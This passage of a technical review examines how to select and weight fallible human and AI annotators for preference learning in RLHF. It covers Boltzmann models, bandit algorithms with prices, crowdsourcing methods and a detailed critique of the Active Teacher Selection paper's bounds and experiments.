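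The type of mistake matters even more than the value of β. We can estimate the size of the gap from the error rate only if mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. Suppose an annotator reads carefully 80% of the time and clicks at random the other 20%. On every pair with a large gap, this person is wrong about 10% of the time. If we model the annotator as Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, we infer a gap of about 2.2 for all of these pairs, whether the true gap is 5 or 50. Accounting for the random clicks helps only partly, because at a gap of 3 they still cut the information in an answer from an annotator with β = 1 by three quarters.

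Systematic mistakes can do even more damage. Chan and colleagues simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, and a learner that treated them as Boltzmann-rational sometimes ended up further from the truth than if it had ignored their behaviour. The learner did much better when it knew the kind of bias, even if it was wrong about the strength. Benefiting from fallible annotators therefore depends on understanding their errors, which is harder than finding annotators who make fewer.

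### Non-lawyers on legal questions

Liu and colleagues conclude from their first theorem that, for questions about law, "we should not exclusively choose law experts, such as lawyers or judges", because people from other fields can add valuable insights.

The theorem does little to support this. Suppose a lawyer judges legal answers with β = 4 and a non-lawyer with β = 0.2. By the information formula, the non-lawyer's answer carries more information only when the gap exceeds about 1.85. At that gap, the lawyer is right 99.9% of the time and the non-lawyer 59%, and measuring the gap with a standard error of 10% would take about 3,000 answers from either. Someone with a β of about 1.3, perhaps a law student, would be a better choice and would get such pairs right 92% of the time.

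If the learner can choose its questions, it can also show the lawyer closer pairs. At a gap of 0.6, the lawyer is right 92% of the time, and each of the lawyer's answers carries more than 100 times as much information as either person's answer at a gap of 1.85. Because legal answers share features, the lawyer's answers on close pairs also help the learner estimate the wide gaps.

The advice also assumes that non-lawyers make random mistakes. If they share a preference for confident but wrong answers, as in the earlier example of fluent replies, asking more non-lawyers would mislead the learner further.

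A sounder reason to ask non-lawyers is that they can judge whether an explanation is clear to the people who will read it, although clarity is a different quality from legal accuracy. Another is that they usually cost less. In the first table, the annotator with β = 4 provides seven times as much information about the close pair as the one with β = 1, so if the first charges ten times as much, the second provides more information for the money. Neither the greedy rule nor the D-optimal algorithm accounts for price.

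## Treating annotators as the arms of a bandit

The selection rules above need every annotator's β in advance, but a developer who has just recruited strangers doesn't have it. In August 2013, only about 3% of the 2.5 million workers registered on the freelancing site oDesk had completed an hour of work there or earned a dollar, according to *Efficient crowdsourcing of unknown experts using bounded multi-armed bandits* (Tran-Thanh, Stein and colleagues, 2014). Bandit methods learn which annotators are reliable during the work. Each annotator is an arm, each query to that annotator is a pull, and the payoff is a correct answer.

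When annotators charge different prices, correct answers per dollar is a poor payoff because it can rank a guesser above a specialist: someone who flips a coin for $1 scores 0.5, while a specialist who is right 95% of the time for $3 scores 0.32. A better measure uses the margin m, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is zero for a guesser. After n independent answers to the same question, the right answer leads by about n × m votes, while chance moves the lead by about √n. The lead therefore becomes clear once n is some multiple of 1/m², at a cost proportional to price/m². The value per dollar is the inverse, m²/price.

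| Annotator | Price | Accuracy | Correct answers per dollar | Margin | m²/price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker | $1 | 65% | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Student | $2 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Specialist | $3 | 95% | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The two measures rank these three in opposite orders. The second measure gives an annotator credit only for determining which item is better, not for determining how much better it is.

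### An upper-confidence rule with prices

Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Algorithms for the Bandit Survey Problem*, adapted a standard bandit algorithm, UCB1, to this measure. After n answers from an annotator, the rule computes the index

(estimated margin + C/√n) / √price

and asks whoever has the highest index. The term C/√n is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large for someone with few answers and shrinks as answers accumulate, so the rule gives newcomers the benefit of the doubt.

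Suppose the developer has $60, sets C to 1 and, for now, learns at once whether each answer was right. Everyone starts with two questions, which cost $12. The specialist is unlucky and gets one of them wrong. The table shows each annotator's record and index over one possible run.

| Spent | Crowdworker | Student | Specialist | Asked next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 1 of 2, 0.71 | 2 of 2, 1.21 | 1 of 2, 0.41 | Student |
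| $20 | 1 of 2, 0.71 | 4 of 6, 0.52 | 1 of 2, 0.41 | Crowdworker |
| $27 | 5 of 9, 0.44 | 4 of 6, 0.52 | 1 of 2, 0.41 | Student |
| $59 | 5 of 9, 0.44 | 18 of 22, 0.60 | 1 of 2, 0.41 | Crowdworker, with the last dollar |

The specialist never gets a third question, although a dollar spent on them would have been worth 1.5 times as much as a dollar spent on the student. The specialist's index changes only when they answer, so it stays at 0.41. At 80% accuracy, the student's index would settle at 0.42, so a larger budget wouldn't get the specialist another question unless the student had a run of wrong answers. Someone who is right 95% of the time makes at least one mistake in their first two answers about one time in ten.

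Asking each annotator five opening questions would cut the risk of losing the specialist this way to about 2%, but it would cost $30, half the budget. The other remedy is a bigger bonus. Abraham and colleagues' proof uses C = √(8 log t), where t is the total number of answers so far. Because C grows without limit, the rule eventually returns to every annotator, and in the example it would return to the specialist after about 16 answers. But the bonus is then so large that it outweighs the differences in margin. With average luck, the rule would split the budget fairly evenly, spending about $17 on the crowdworker, $20 on the student and $24 on the specialist. In their experiments, Abraham and colleagues got the best results with C = 1.

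Trying every annotator once uses more of the budget when the pool is large. *CoWeaver* (2026), which matches people and AI agents to scientific tasks, reports that this used up most of the budget with 20 candidates and 25 rounds. In many crowds the number of annotators grows with the number of items, so each person gives only a handful of labels. Dekel and Shamir (2009) point out in *Vox Populi* that this is too few to assess each person reliably.

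### Payoffs that nobody sees

The example assumed that the developer could see which answers were right, but a developer who knew that would have no reason to ask annotators. Abraham and colleagues write that in their problem the value of an answer is neither revealed to the algorithm nor explicitly defined. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models one annotator's label as a random draw from the whole population's preferences. Under this model, if 60% of people prefer response A, a vote for B is not a mistake. Bandit methods therefore need to use something other than correctness as the payoff.

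Agreement with the majority is the easiest reward to define, though it requires several answers to each query. In the earlier example of fluent but false replies, a bandit that rewards agreement would stop asking the two annotators who checked the facts, and the agreement of the other three would rise from 93% to 94%. This does more lasting damage than a bad estimate of reliability, which a developer with a full set of answers can correct later by reanalysing them under better assumptions. If the bandit has dropped the careful annotators, their answers to later queries will be missing. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected answers as one of the choices a developer must make. It finds that existing pipelines handle such choices in very different ways, often without fully stating the reasons.

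Test questions with known answers give a true payoff, but they are expensive. The developer would need to ask each annotator about 37 of them to separate the student's 80% from the specialist's 95% by two standard errors. That would cost $185, three times the budget in the example, and none of the answers would give the reward model new information. Such tests also tend to be too easy, as explained earlier.

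The reward for asking an annotator can also be the reduction in the learner's uncertainty, which can be calculated without knowing the true label. *Active Learning from Multiple Knowledge Sources* chooses the annotator whose label should provide the most information about the true label. Suppose the learner assigns A and B equal probability of being better, and estimates that an annotator is right 95% of the time. Either answer moves the learner to 95% confidence and reduces its uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.29. The reward is 0.71 bits whether the answer is right or wrong. It would be the same if the annotator were really right only 60% of the time, so the learner can't detect from the rewards that its estimate is wrong.

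Now suppose the learner is wrongly 90% sure that A is better, and the same annotator correctly answers B. The learner's confidence in A falls to 32%, and its uncertainty rises from 0.47 to 0.91 bits. A bandit that scores annotators by the reduction in uncertainty they actually achieved would penalise this annotator for correcting a mistake. Scoring by the expected reduction, as the selection rules of the previous section do, avoids the penalty but relies entirely on the annotator's assumed reliability.

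### Crowdsourcing methods, 2009 to 2014

Most of these ideas come from work on paid crowds that label images, documents and search results. *Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2009) introduced IEThresh, which computes a confidence interval for each annotator's accuracy and drops those whose upper limit is below a threshold. An annotator with few answers has a wide interval, so a poor start is less likely to exclude them. Everyone above the threshold labels the next item, so IEThresh is more a filter than a choice of one arm. On datasets such as one of edible and poisonous mushrooms, it reached a given accuracy with less than half the queries needed when asking everyone, and less than a third of those needed with random selection.

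Abraham and colleagues studied a narrower task, the bandit survey problem. A developer has one multiple-choice question and several crowds, each with a known price, and wants the correct answer at the lowest cost for a tolerable error rate. The algorithm chooses a crowd, receives one random member's answer, and repeats until one option is far enough ahead. It estimates a crowd's margin from how consistently that crowd's members answer, so it needs no answer key. For a crowd of ten, an 8 to 2 split gives an estimate of 0.6 and a 5 to 5 split gives zero.

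The method works only if the most common answer in every crowd is the correct one, because a crowd that agrees on a wrong answer would look excellent. Given that assumption and equal prices, Abraham and colleagues prove a limit on how much more the upper-confidence rule costs than always asking the best crowd. The extra cost is at most a constant times log T times the sum of 1/(difference in margin)² over the other crowds, where T is the largest number of answers allowed. They tested this rule and Thompson sampling, which draws a margin for each crowd at random from the current belief and asks the crowd with the highest draw. The costs below are relative to choosing at random among three equally priced crowds, for the same error rate.

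| Margins of the three crowds | Sum in the bound | Upper-confidence rule | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0, 0 | 22 | 60–70% | about 40% |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 50 | 80–90% | about 70% |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 200 | 90–100% | 80–90% |

When the crowds are similar, the algorithm takes longer to find the best one and gains less by finding it. Thompson sampling did best throughout, although the proof doesn't cover it.

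Abraham and colleagues also show that mixing crowds can work better than looking for the single best one when there are more than two possible answers, such as when annotators can call a tie. Suppose A is the better response. One crowd answers A 41% of the time, B 40% and "tie" 19%, and another answers A 41%, B 19% and "tie" 40%. Each has a margin of 0.01, so either would need on the order of 10,000 answers. An even mixture of the two answers A 41% of the time and each alternative 29.5%, a margin of 0.115, so it needs about 130 times fewer answers. With only two possible answers, they prove that, under mild conditions, mixing crowds never beats the best one.

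Tran-Thanh and colleagues studied how to spend a fixed budget when each worker can do only a limited number of tasks. Their algorithm, bounded ε-first, spends a fraction ε of the budget on trying everyone equally. It then ranks the workers by estimated quality per dollar, gives the top worker as many tasks as that worker will take, and moves down the list until the money runs out. They prove that, with high probability, the regret (the shortfall from what an employer who knew everyone's quality would achieve) grows no faster than the budget to the power 2/3. Multiplying the budget by eight therefore multiplies the bound by four, which halves the bound on regret per dollar.

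They tested the algorithm in simulated software projects, using the prices and client ratings of more than 30,000 Java programmers on oDesk, with ε set to 0.15. The table gives the total quality of the work as a share of the optimum.

| Budget | Bounded ε-first | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 61% | 54% |
| $5,000 | 75% | 42% |
| $30,000 | 78% | 55% |
| $100,000 | 78% | 45% |

Elsewhere, Tran-Thanh and colleagues report about 95% of the optimum for budgets from $5,000 to $20,000, which is hard to reconcile with the 75% in the table. Much of the advantage comes from the limits on each worker's hours, which several of the alternatives handled badly. The researchers had to invent these limits because oDesk didn't publish them. At $500, where the limits matter less, the best alternative gave everyone one trial task, hired the most promising, and came within seven points.

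The algorithm assumes that the employer can see how good each hour's work was, but nobody can test a preference label the way a client can test a program. Ranking by quality per dollar would also bring back the problem of the cheap guesser, so a developer using the method for labels would have to rank by something like m²/price instead.

### Bandits whose arms are the responses

Much recent work on RLHF uses dueling bandits. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms and finds out only which one won, as *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) explains. This looks similar to treating annotators as arms but solves a different problem, because the arms are items, such as responses to a prompt, and the annotator only compares them.

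*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, learns which responses to compare but not whom to ask, because the judge is always the same language model. One of its rules considers every pair of responses to a prompt, computes an optimistic estimate of the chance that one beats the other, and selects the pair with the highest estimate. The judge, Qwen 3 235B, then scores the responses for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following.

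*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method closer to choosing annotators. The learner pulls arms with visible payoffs and can also pay a fixed price to have a rater compare two of them. It considers asking only when the two best arms seem to have similar payoffs, and it takes the rater's competence into account. There is only one rater, so the learner decides only when to ask. The hidden utility bandit in the next section hides the payoffs and adds a choice of annotators.

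### Choosing by the question

A plain bandit keeps one running score per annotator, and comparing these scores is fair only if the annotators get similarly hard questions. Under the Boltzmann model, an annotator with β = 4 is right 73% of the time when the reward gap is 0.25, while a less reliable annotator with β = 1 is right 95% of the time when the gap is 3. If the developer sends the hardest pairs to the best annotator, a bandit that compares accuracy can rank that annotator last.

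A contextual bandit receives a description of the case before it chooses an arm, so it can learn that one annotator is good at chemistry and another at code. Gao and Saar-Tsechansky (2021), in *Cost-Accuracy Aware Adaptive Labeling for Active Learning*, studied annotators whose prices differ and whose accuracy varies from item to item. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) labels a stream of cases with doctors whose reliability is unknown at the start, and spends more of their time on the uncertain cases.

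*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) applies an upper-confidence rule to experts who charge for numerical predictions. The learner can make its own prediction for free, or pay an expert and either accept the answer or correct it for that expert's known tendencies. On four data streams, three built on weather records, this method had a lower average cost than all seven existing methods compared. Most of the gain may come from the corrections, because when rival routing rules used the same correction method, the new rule matched the stronger of them on three streams and beat it only on the fourth.

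On two of the weather streams, the experts were trained prediction models, and their predictions could eventually be checked against the actual temperature. A contextual bandit over preference annotators would have to use one of the substitute payoffs instead.

### Dividing the work between people and AI judges

A language model that compares responses is also an annotator, and it is cheap and always available. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model first labels all the pairs. A reward model trained on those labels then helps find clusters of pairs that the language model probably got wrong, and people label only those. The paper reports that this matches the quality of full human annotation while removing most of the human effort. The method should catch erratic mistakes better than consistent ones. If the language model always prefers longer replies, the reward model will presumably learn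 that preference too, and the resulting mistakes will not stand out.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* also uses the human labels to improve the labels that language models produce. When a language model labels a new pair, its prompt includes up to eight similar pairs that people have verified. A person's answer therefore helps with later queries as well as its own. A bandit that scored each answer separately would not count this benefit.

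*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) uses experimental design to choose comparisons for people and AI judges, with a separate budget for each. On data from Arena, where people vote on pairs of model responses, the method predicted held-out human choices 1.4 percentage points more accurately than a design that used only people (95% interval 0.3 to 2.5, over 15 random splits). Part of this gain may come from having more labels. The relative gain shrank as the budget for AI judgements grew, so careful selection seems to matter most when even AI labels are scarce.

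A panel of AI judges is often less reliable than its size suggests. If two judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If one is effectively a copy of the other, an answer they agree on is still right only 80% of the time. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) warns that judges with different names or prompts may turn out to be near-copies once the current panel's answers are known. A bandit that scores each judge separately would rate both copies highly and pay for both.

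Routing systems also need a standard for judging human answers. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) sends each e-commerce labelling task either to a person or to a model, which answers quickly or after slower reasoning. It treats human review as the truth, although the paper acknowledges that people disagree, especially on subjective rules. The system can therefore learn where the AI fails, but it cannot detect when the AI is right and the human reviewer is wrong.

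### Annotators who tire, improve or leave

*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) notes that standard bandit algorithms assume an arm's payoffs don't change over time or depend on how often the arm has been pulled. This assumption fails for annotators because people get tired. A bandit that finds a good annotator sends them more and more work, which may wear them out.

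Suppose the specialist is right on 38 of their first 40 answers and then, tired, on 14 of the next 20. Their overall record is 87%, still better than the student's 80%, but their current accuracy is about 70%. A score based only on the last 20 answers would show the drop, with a standard error of about 10 points. A shorter window would detect changes faster but produce more false alarms. The opposite problem arises with a beginner who would improve with practice, because early mistakes can exclude them before they improve. Fatigue also wears off with rest, so an annotator's accuracy can change while the bandit isn't selecting them.

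In *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010) extended their earlier work to annotators whose accuracy changes over time. They report that their method tracked each annotator's true accuracy quite well without test questions, and that it predicted the true labels better than a majority vote of all annotators.

*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025), a master's thesis, models annotators' mood and fatigue directly. A recommender system ranks the available annotators by past accuracy, mood, fatigue and the item to be labelled. Mortágua tested it on five standard classification datasets, including wine quality and handwritten digits, with simulated annotators whose mood followed a daily rhythm and whose fatigue lowered performance by 2% or 4%. Including mood and fatigue reduced labelling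 errors and made the trained model less uncertain, but improved its accuracy less. Mortágua assumed that mood and fatigue affect accuracy and that the system can observe both. A developer working with real annotators would have to ask them how they felt or infer it from signs such as slower answers.

Annotators may also be unavailable. scikit-activeml's public implementation of the 2009 interval-estimation method assumes that every annotator is available, and the strategy is undefined otherwise. As a stopgap, the code gives priority to the items that the most annotators can label, which may be the wrong choice if only one specialist can judge the hardest items. A cap on hours, like the one in Tran-Thanh and colleagues' model, also changes how best to use an expert. If the specialist can answer only 20 queries a day, the developer should save them for pairs that the student would probably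 get wrong, even when the specialist has the highest index on every pair.

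## The hidden utility bandit and active teacher selection

In most of the bandit problems above, the learner asks a question at every step. A system already in use can also act on what it has learned, so each question delays useful action. *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) models the choice between asking and acting as a new problem, the hidden utility bandit (HUB), and proposes a planning method for it, active teacher selection (ATS). The revised version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in May 2026, adds bounds on the number of queries.

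### The choice between acting and asking

A HUB consists of

- items, each with a utility (reward) that the learner cannot see,
- arms, each of which produces items at random with fixed probabilities,
- annotators, each with a β and a price per query,
- a query profile, which fixes how often each pair of items comes up for comparison,
- a discount factor γ, which multiplies the value of a reward by γ for every step the learner has to wait.

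The learner knows everything except the utilities and the arms' probabilities. At each step it either pulls an arm or asks an annotator. If it pulls an arm, it sees which item comes out and earns that item's utility, but never sees what the utility is. If it asks, it gets a random pair from the query profile with the annotator's answer, and pays the price of asking. It tries to maximize the expected discounted total. All annotators share one utility function.

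The arms in the previous section were annotators, but here they are ways of acting. When the learner asks a question, it pays the question's price and loses the utility that an arm would have earned in that step. The learner chooses whom to ask but not which pair to ask about, although in Liu and colleagues' simulation the choice of question mattered more than the choice of annotator. A HUB could treat each combination of annotator and pair as a separate action, but Freedman and colleagues left this out to concentrate on the choice of annotator.

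The main example is a system that recommends AI conferences to a doctoral student. Application papers have a relevance of 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. The conferences are real, but the numbers are arbitrary.

| Conference | Application | Benchmark | Theory | Expected relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 |

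The expected utility of a paper from ICLR is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6. Each day the system either recommends a conference, from which the student reads a random paper, or asks one of three professors to compare two types of paper. The professors have β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. They charge nothing, so the only loss from asking a question is that the student reads no paper that day.

If application papers were worth 6 instead of 8, ICLR would fall to 5.0 and ICML to 5.2. The best recommendation would change, even though the three types of paper would still rank in the same order. ICLR's lead over ICML is 0.6 times the gap between application and benchmark papers, minus 0.2 times the gap between benchmark and theory papers, so ICLR is better when the first gap is more than a third of the second. Only the ratio of the gaps matters, so getting every β wrong by the same factor would not change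 the recommendation.

### Beliefs and tree search

ATS first rewrites the HUB as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for making a series of decisions when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden state consists of the utilities and the arms' probabilities. Unlike in most POMDPs, this state stays fixed, which makes the problem simpler. At each step, the learner either pulls an arm and receives its expected utility as a reward, or asks an annotator and receives a negative reward equal to the price.

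The learner's belief assigns a probability to every possible state. The learner updates this belief by Bayes' theorem, as in the greedy rule of Barnett and colleagues, but uses the items the arms produce as well as the annotators' answers.

Suppose the system thinks application papers are equally likely to be worth 8 or 6, and knows everything else. An annotator with β = 1 compares an application paper with a benchmark paper. The annotator has a 5% chance of preferring the benchmark paper if application papers are worth 8 (a gap of 3), and a 27% chance if they are worth 6 (a gap of 1). If the annotator does prefer the benchmark paper, the probability that application papers are worth 6 would rise from 50% to 85%, and ICML would become the better recommendation by a small margin.

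Whether the question is worth a day depends on how much the answer would improve later recommendations. Freedman and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99, so the days after today together count 99 times as much as today. The table compares two kinds of uncertainty and assumes that one question would completely resolve either kind.

| What the system doesn't know | Expected relevance now | After the answer | Gain over all later days | Cost of one day |
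|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether application papers are worth 8 or 6 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 5.8 |
| Whether the three types are worth 8, 5, 1 or 1, 5, 8 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 139 | 4.9 |

Learning which types are better is worth about 28 days of reading, but learning whether application papers are worth 8 or 6 is worth less than two. Freedman and colleagues nevertheless motivate the problem with the second case. They write that asking the noisy professor (β = 0.01) may sometimes be more informative than asking the accurate one (β = 50), because the noisy professor's mistakes reveal the size of the gap. This is true once the order is certain, since the accurate professor would get a gap of 1 wrong only once in about 5 × 10²¹ answers. But the noisy professor picks the application paper 50.75% of the time if it is worth 8 and 50.25% if it is worth 6, and telling these rates apart by two standard errors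 takes about 40,000 answers. With an annotator at β = 1 it would take about 16, which is still far more than the knowledge is worth.

Exact planning would have to consider every sequence of actions and results, so ATS uses an approximate method, POMCPOW. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, developed it for problems such as driving and tracking. The planner draws a possible state at random from the belief, such as one in which application papers are worth 8, and simulates a series of actions in it. At each point it picks the action with the highest average result so far plus a bonus for rarely tried actions, much like the upper-confidence rule for annotators. Each result leads to a new branch of a tree. When the simulation reaches a branch the planner hasn't visited before, a simple policy called a rollout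 continues it to roughly estimate the remaining reward. The planner updates the averages along the path, repeats this many times, and takes the action with the best average. After seeing the real result, it updates the belief and starts again.

Freedman and colleagues compared three rollout policies. One took any action at random, one pulled arms at random, and one always pulled the arm that looked best under the current belief. The "best arm" policy earned the most, which they attribute to it resembling what the learner would do. However, this policy never asks another question, so if changing the recommendation takes several answers, the planner can account for their full benefit only if the tree is deep enough to contain all of them.

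The greedy rule of Barnett and colleagues looks only one answer ahead and is designed only to reduce error. ATS can plan several questions together, or ask none if none is worth asking. Assistance games are at the other extreme. In these games, a person and an AI system both act to achieve the person's goals, and the person may choose to teach. Solving them takes an enormous amount of computation, which Freedman and colleagues avoid by assuming that annotators speak only when asked and always follow the Boltzmann formula.

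### Convergence and query counts

Freedman and colleagues compare ATS with a fixed-schedule method they call naive inference. At each of the first T steps, it either pulls a random arm or asks a question, with equal probability. It then estimates each arm's probabilities from the items observed, and uses the answers to estimate the gaps by solving the Boltzmann formula for Δ. After that, it always pulls the arm with the highest estimated utility.

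They prove that the estimates converge on the true utilities and arm probabilities as T grows, because every frequency approaches the true probability and the formula turns probabilities into gaps. But the last line of their pseudocode converts gaps into utilities correctly only if the lowest possible utility is 0 and the worst item has that utility. With bounds of 1 and 8, it would give application papers a utility of 9. The mistake stretches and shifts all the utilities alike, so it doesn't change which arm looks best.

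Freedman and colleagues write that ATS inherits guarantees from POMCPOW, so that with enough simulations per step it picks the best possible action for the current belief. They cite Sunberg and Kochenderfer, who end their paper by noting that the theoretical properties of POMCPOW "remain to be proven". In *Sparse Tree Search Optimality Guarantees in POMDPs with Continuous Observation Spaces*, Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg (2019) confirmed that no such guarantee existed and proved one for a simplified algorithm, which is practical only for toy problems because it expands every branch of the tree.

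The claim can probably be repaired for the HUB. POMCPOW was designed for continuous observations, such as the exact distance to an object. Older planners fail on these because no observation occurs twice, so every branch contains a single simulated state. The planner then acts as if one more step would remove all uncertainty, so it doesn't act to gather information. In one of Sunberg and Kochenderfer's tests, where an agent had to detour to a place with good visibility before it could find its goal, POMCPOW scored 56 and a similar planner without its weighted samples scored −7. The conference example has only nine possible observations (three items, and two answers to each of three pairs), so this difficulty doesn't arise. Freedman and colleagues also cite the original paper on POMCP, the older planner that POMCPOW extends, which was built for discrete problems like this one.

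None of this determines how many simulations or questions are enough. Freedman and colleagues say that finite-time bounds for ATS are hard to obtain because the value of information and the value of acting depend on each other. Such bounds exist for simpler problems. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, treated alignment as a contextual dueling bandit, in which the learner picks responses and decides whether to ask for a comparison, but doesn't choose between annotators. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound on regret grows as d²/Δ and their bound on the number of queries as d²/Δ², where d is the number of features and Δ is the gap between the best response and its rivals. Halving the gap therefore doubles the regret bound and quadruples the query bound.

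The 2026 version of the ATS paper adds two bounds on the number of queries, and both have errors. The first is meant to be the largest number of queries t needed to learn the utilities with confidence κ:

t ≤ r(1 − p)/(pκ),

where r is the number of correct answers required and p is the lowest accuracy of any annotator on any pair. This number falls as κ rises, so greater confidence would take fewer queries. At p = 1 it is zero, although collecting r correct answers takes at least r queries. With r = 30 and p = 0.75, the bound is 20 queries for 50% confidence and about 11 for 95%. The true number for 95% is about 46.

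The mistake is in how Freedman and colleagues set up the proof. They require a probability of at least κ that exactly t wrong answers come before the r-th correct one. They should instead require a probability of at least κ that t queries are enough. Markov's inequality, which the proof already uses, would then give a bound with 1 − κ instead of κ in the denominator and with the r correct answers added to the total.

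The second bound is meant to be the smallest number of queries that gives at least one correct answer on every pair of N items:

t ≥ log(κ/p) × N(N − 1)/(2 log(1 − p)).

The proof starts from (1 − p)ᵗ × p ≥ κ, takes logarithms and divides by log(1 − p). That logarithm is negative, so the inequality should reverse, which would make the result an upper bound. The starting inequality is also wrong, because its left side is the probability that the first correct answer comes after exactly t wrong ones. For three items, p = 0.75 and κ = 0.95, the formula gives a minimum of −0.5 queries.

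A correct calculation starts with the chance of at least one correct answer in n tries, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or 98.4% for three tries at p = 0.75. Asking three times about each of the three pairs, nine queries in all, therefore gives a 95% chance of at least one correct answer on every pair.

Even correct versions of the bounds would be of limited use, because the learner can't tell which answers are correct, and correct answers reveal only the order of the items. Freedman and colleagues say the bounds are informative if at least one annotator has a β above zero and at least one pair has a gap. But p is a minimum over all annotators and pairs, so a single professor who guesses, like the one in the conference example, brings it down to 0.5.

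### The conference experiments

Freedman and colleagues created 20 versions of the conference problem with different utilities and conference contents, all with the same three professors. They ran each method 25 times on each version, for 1,000 steps per run. The fixed-schedule method explored for 50, 100 or 200 steps. One random policy chose from all six actions, and another chose from only the three conferences.

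ATS earned the highest discounted reward. It found the best conference about as often as the fixed schedules with 100 and 200 steps of exploration, and it estimated the utilities more accurately than any fixed schedule. It asked fewer questions at the start but kept asking occasionally throughout the run.

Much of the lead over the fixed schedules comes from discounting. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 of the 1,000 steps account for 63% of the total weight. The table shows this effect in the worked example, assuming that the fixed schedules always recommend ICLR after exploring, which is the best they could do.

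| Policy | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| ICLR from the first day | 660 |
| A random conference every day | 513 |
| Explore for 50 days, then ICLR | 501 |
| Explore for 100 days, then ICLR | 404 |
| Explore for 200 days, then ICLR | 311 |

In this example, a policy that never learns outperforms a fixed schedule that takes 50 days to learn everything. A fixed schedule can compete only if it explores briefly, which requires a good annotator.

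The fixed schedules had a very poor professor. Freedman and colleagues write that they used the "intermediate" one, but that professor's β is 0.01. On a pair with a gap of 3, this professor is right 50.75% of the time. After 1,000 answers about that pair, the estimate of the gap would have a standard error of 6.3. The majority of those answers would favour the better item only 68% of the time, and raising that to 95% would take about 12,000 answers. If the learner starts with no idea which item is better, the 1,000 answers provide about 0.15 bits of information about which it is, while a single answer from the professor with β = 50 provides a full bit.

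The longest schedule includes only about 100 questions, or 33 per pair. With that many, the standard error of each gap is about 35, and the majority is correct about 53% of the time. The pseudocode divides the questions among all three professors, which would leave only 11 useful answers per pair.

Neither of the other professors would have worked with this method. The first has β = 0, and the formula for the gap divides by β. The third never makes a mistake on these pairs, so the estimated probability is 1 and the formula gives an infinite gap. ATS doesn't have this problem because it updates a belief over a limited set of utilities. The comparison is therefore between a Bayesian learner with access to a flawless annotator and a learner with almost no information, so it doesn't support Freedman and colleagues' claim that the flexible schedule explains the difference in performance.

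The fixed schedules' success is hard to explain. According to the paper, every method except the random ones recommended the best conference about twice as often as a random choice would, or roughly two-thirds of the time. With answers this uninformative, the rule should have picked ICLR in the worked example little more than a third of the time. The code may have used different parameters from the paper's, or the fixed schedules may have received better answers than the intermediate professor's.

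A more demanding baseline would be to ask the accurate professor ten questions and then recommend whichever conference looked best. Randomly chosen pairs would cover all three comparisons in 5.5 questions on average, enough to establish the order of the types. Freedman and colleagues criticise the rule of always asking the annotator with the highest β, and they describe the greedy rule as a simpler relative of ATS, but they test neither. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback and Active Teacher Selection (RLHF and ATS)* (2024), a summary of a talk by Freedman from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), reports that ATS clearly outperformed random selection and heuristics. The only heuristics in the published comparison are the fixed schedules.

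### Chosen and random annotators

A second experiment tests the effect of choosing the annotator. In one version of ATS, the planner chose which of the three professors to ask. In the other, it could decide only when to ask, and a random professor answered. The first version earned more throughout. The second pulled all the arms about equally often and usually failed to identify the best one.

This is better evidence for choosing annotators, because both versions plan in the same way. The result may still depend heavily on the pool. Two of the three professors guess almost at random and the third is perfect, so choosing helps only by avoiding the first two. A rule that always asked the accurate professor would presumably do as well as ATS. Testing a pool with β values of 0.5, 1 and 2 would show whether ATS can also handle less obvious choices.

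The size of the advantage is surprising if the random version recorded who gave each answer, because it could then ignore the guessers and would need only about three times as many questions. If it didn't, each answer would be right about 67% of the time, and reaching 95% accuracy would take a majority vote over about 20 answers per pair. Freedman and colleagues don't specify how the random version updates its belief.

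Freedman and colleagues also varied the professors' prices, using 1, 2 and 3 units times a common multiplier. As prices rose, ATS asked fewer questions and took longer to find the best conference, and its total reward fell slightly. This is the right response, and the small size of the loss makes sense. At 3 units each, six questions cost 18, compared with a possible total of 660 in the worked example. (The paper's two definitions disagree about the sign of prices. One adds the price to the learner's reward and the other subtracts it, while the listed prices are negative. Read literally, the second would pay the learner to ask questions. Since ATS asked less as prices rose, the code presumably follows the first.)

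### Testing vaccines

The second case study treats a COVID-19 vaccine trial as a HUB. The arms are Vaccine A, Vaccine B and no vaccine. The items are the symptoms a patient then shows, and the annotators are three kinds of test.

| Arm | No symptoms (8) | Cough (3) | Fever (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine A | 90% | 10% | 0% | 7.5 |
| Vaccine B | 60% | 30% | 10% | 5.75 |
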